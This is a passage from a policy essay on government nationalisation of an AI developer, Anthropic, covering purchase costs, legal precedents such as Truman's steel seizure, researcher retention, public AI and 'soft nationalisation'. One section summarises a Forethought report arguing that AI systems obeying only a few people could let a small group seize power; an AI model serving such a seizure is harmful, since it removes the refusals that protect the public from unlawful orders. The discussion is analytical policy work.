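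The government would own the company after buying it, so the purchase price would not be a loss in the way that ordinary spending is. Borrowing $1.75 trillion at 4 per cent interest would cost $70 billion a year, and the company's profits might eventually cover some of that. But the price reflects what investors expect a private Anthropic to earn, so a public owner that slowed the company's research or limited its sales would be paying for profits it did not plan to make.

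The president cannot carry out such a purchase alone. In April 1952, during the Korean War, Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. In June the Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three. No law authorised the seizure, and Congress had rejected a proposal in 1947 to give presidents that power. In an influential separate opinion, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when he acts with Congress's approval and weakest when he acts against its will. The mills went back to their owners, and the workers then went on strike for more than seven weeks.

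Woodrow Wilson's takeover of the railways in 1917 had a firmer legal basis because Congress had passed a law in 1916 allowing it in wartime. The Defense Production Act, by contrast, now lets the government have its orders filled before those of a company's other customers, but not take ownership of the company. The original Act of 1950 also contained powers to requisition property, but Congress let them lapse in 1953.

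A government could more easily take over a company in financial trouble. Parliament got its first real control of the East India Company in return for a loan, and the American government acquired General Motors through bankruptcy. A developer that had promised hundreds of billions of dollars to its computing suppliers, and then lost its customers, might welcome a rescue. The government would pay less, but the developer would probably have fallen behind its competitors.

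#### Keeping the researchers

The government could not stop researchers from resigning after a takeover, because the Constitution bans involuntary servitude. Many of them hold shares, and the compensation the government would legally have to pay for those shares would make it easier for them to leave. Ordinary federal salaries stop at about $200,000 a year, while leading AI researchers can earn millions.

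The government owns its nuclear weapons laboratories but hires outside organisations to run them, as it once hired Bell to run Sandia. A similar arrangement could get round the pay limit by leaving Anthropic's managers and pay scales in place, but the government would then depend on the managers it was supposed to control. The Manhattan Project, which supporters of a national project cite, recruited many of the world's best physicists during a world war, when most of them feared that Germany would build the atomic bomb first. Researchers who opposed a takeover would have less reason to cooperate, and competitors would offer them jobs.

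#### The case for public ownership

Supporters of a takeover argue that a public owner could put safety before revenue. If the government took over all the leading American developers, it could also end the race between them without an antitrust waiver. It could guard the models with military security and give the public the profits. These benefits would be large if AI is about as dangerous as some of its makers believe. But supporters assume that the government would use its control to slow development. A government racing China could just as easily remove the commercial limits on speed, and a public owner that answered to the Pentagon might have been less cautious about autonomous weapons than Anthropic was.

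Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, have argued for several years for a different approach, "public AI", in which public bodies openly build and run models alongside the commercial ones. Switzerland has tried this on a small scale. In 2025 two of its federal universities and its national supercomputing centre released a model, Apertus, along with its training data and methods. Apertus was far weaker than the leading commercial models.

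A government could set up a public AI developer without buying out a private one. The public developer could show regulators what training and safety testing cost, as the Tennessee Valley Authority did for electricity, and give the government an alternative if a private developer refused its terms. But it could not force a private developer to delay a model, and building frontier models would take billions of dollars a year and the same scarce researchers that private developers need.

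#### Soft nationalisation

In 2024 the think tank Convergence Analysis used the term "soft nationalisation" for control that governments gradually build up over AI companies without buying them. Officials can put conditions on contracts, require security clearances, place evaluators inside companies, restrict exports and decide who gets access to public land or electricity. Each measure is modest, but together they may leave a company little freedom.

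The June executive order and the export controls on Fable 5 are American examples. Such measures cost much less than buying a developer, keep the researchers in their jobs and are easier to reverse. But they leave it unclear who is responsible. If a minister takes over a water company or a steelworks, voters know whom to blame when something goes wrong. But if a developer drops a safeguard after a private conversation with officials, nobody outside may learn of it, and there is no order for a court to review. The meetings at which Chinese regulators told Ant what to change worked in much the same way.

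### Protecting people from the state

A government with exclusive control of the most capable AI would also be dangerous. In a 2025 report for the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson and two colleagues argued that advanced AI could make it easier for a small group to seize power. Rulers have always needed soldiers, police and officials, some of whom refuse unlawful orders. If AI systems could do that work and obeyed only a few people, such refusals would no longer be an obstacle. They also warned that executives of an AI company could try to seize power, so moving control to a government may only change who could abuse it.

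A licensing system that let the government block any model would also make it easier to punish a company for its speech, as Judge Lin found the government had done to Anthropic. A president could approve friendly companies' models quickly and delay critics' models. Officials might start testing models for political views as well as dangerous abilities.

Courts can limit this, but the two that heard Anthropic's case disagreed, and export law leaves little room for review. A licensing law would therefore need to list the risks that justify blocking a model, require written reasons and set a short deadline for a judge to hear an appeal. A developer that waited a year for a ruling would lose most of a model's commercial life even if it won the appeal.

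Congress controls the money for any takeover and can put an end date on emergency powers, as it did in 1953. Its refusal to authorise seizures also helped defeat Truman's steel seizure. It is a weaker check when the president's party holds a majority and does not want to oppose him. Splitting the work between agencies would help, for example by keeping the Pentagon, which is a customer, out of decisions on releases.

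Having several rival developers provides a protection that judges and legislators cannot. If the government took control of one company, newspapers, opposition parties and the courts could still use strong models from others. Employees of rival companies were also able to support Anthropic in court, which would have been harder if they had all worked for the same public agency. But rivals limit a government only if some of them are willing to refuse it.

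A single national developer would be easier to inspect and would have no domestic rival to race, but it would remove that protection. Under Amodei's outline, several companies would remain under the same safety rules. The government would have to justify each refusal and would not own what it refused.
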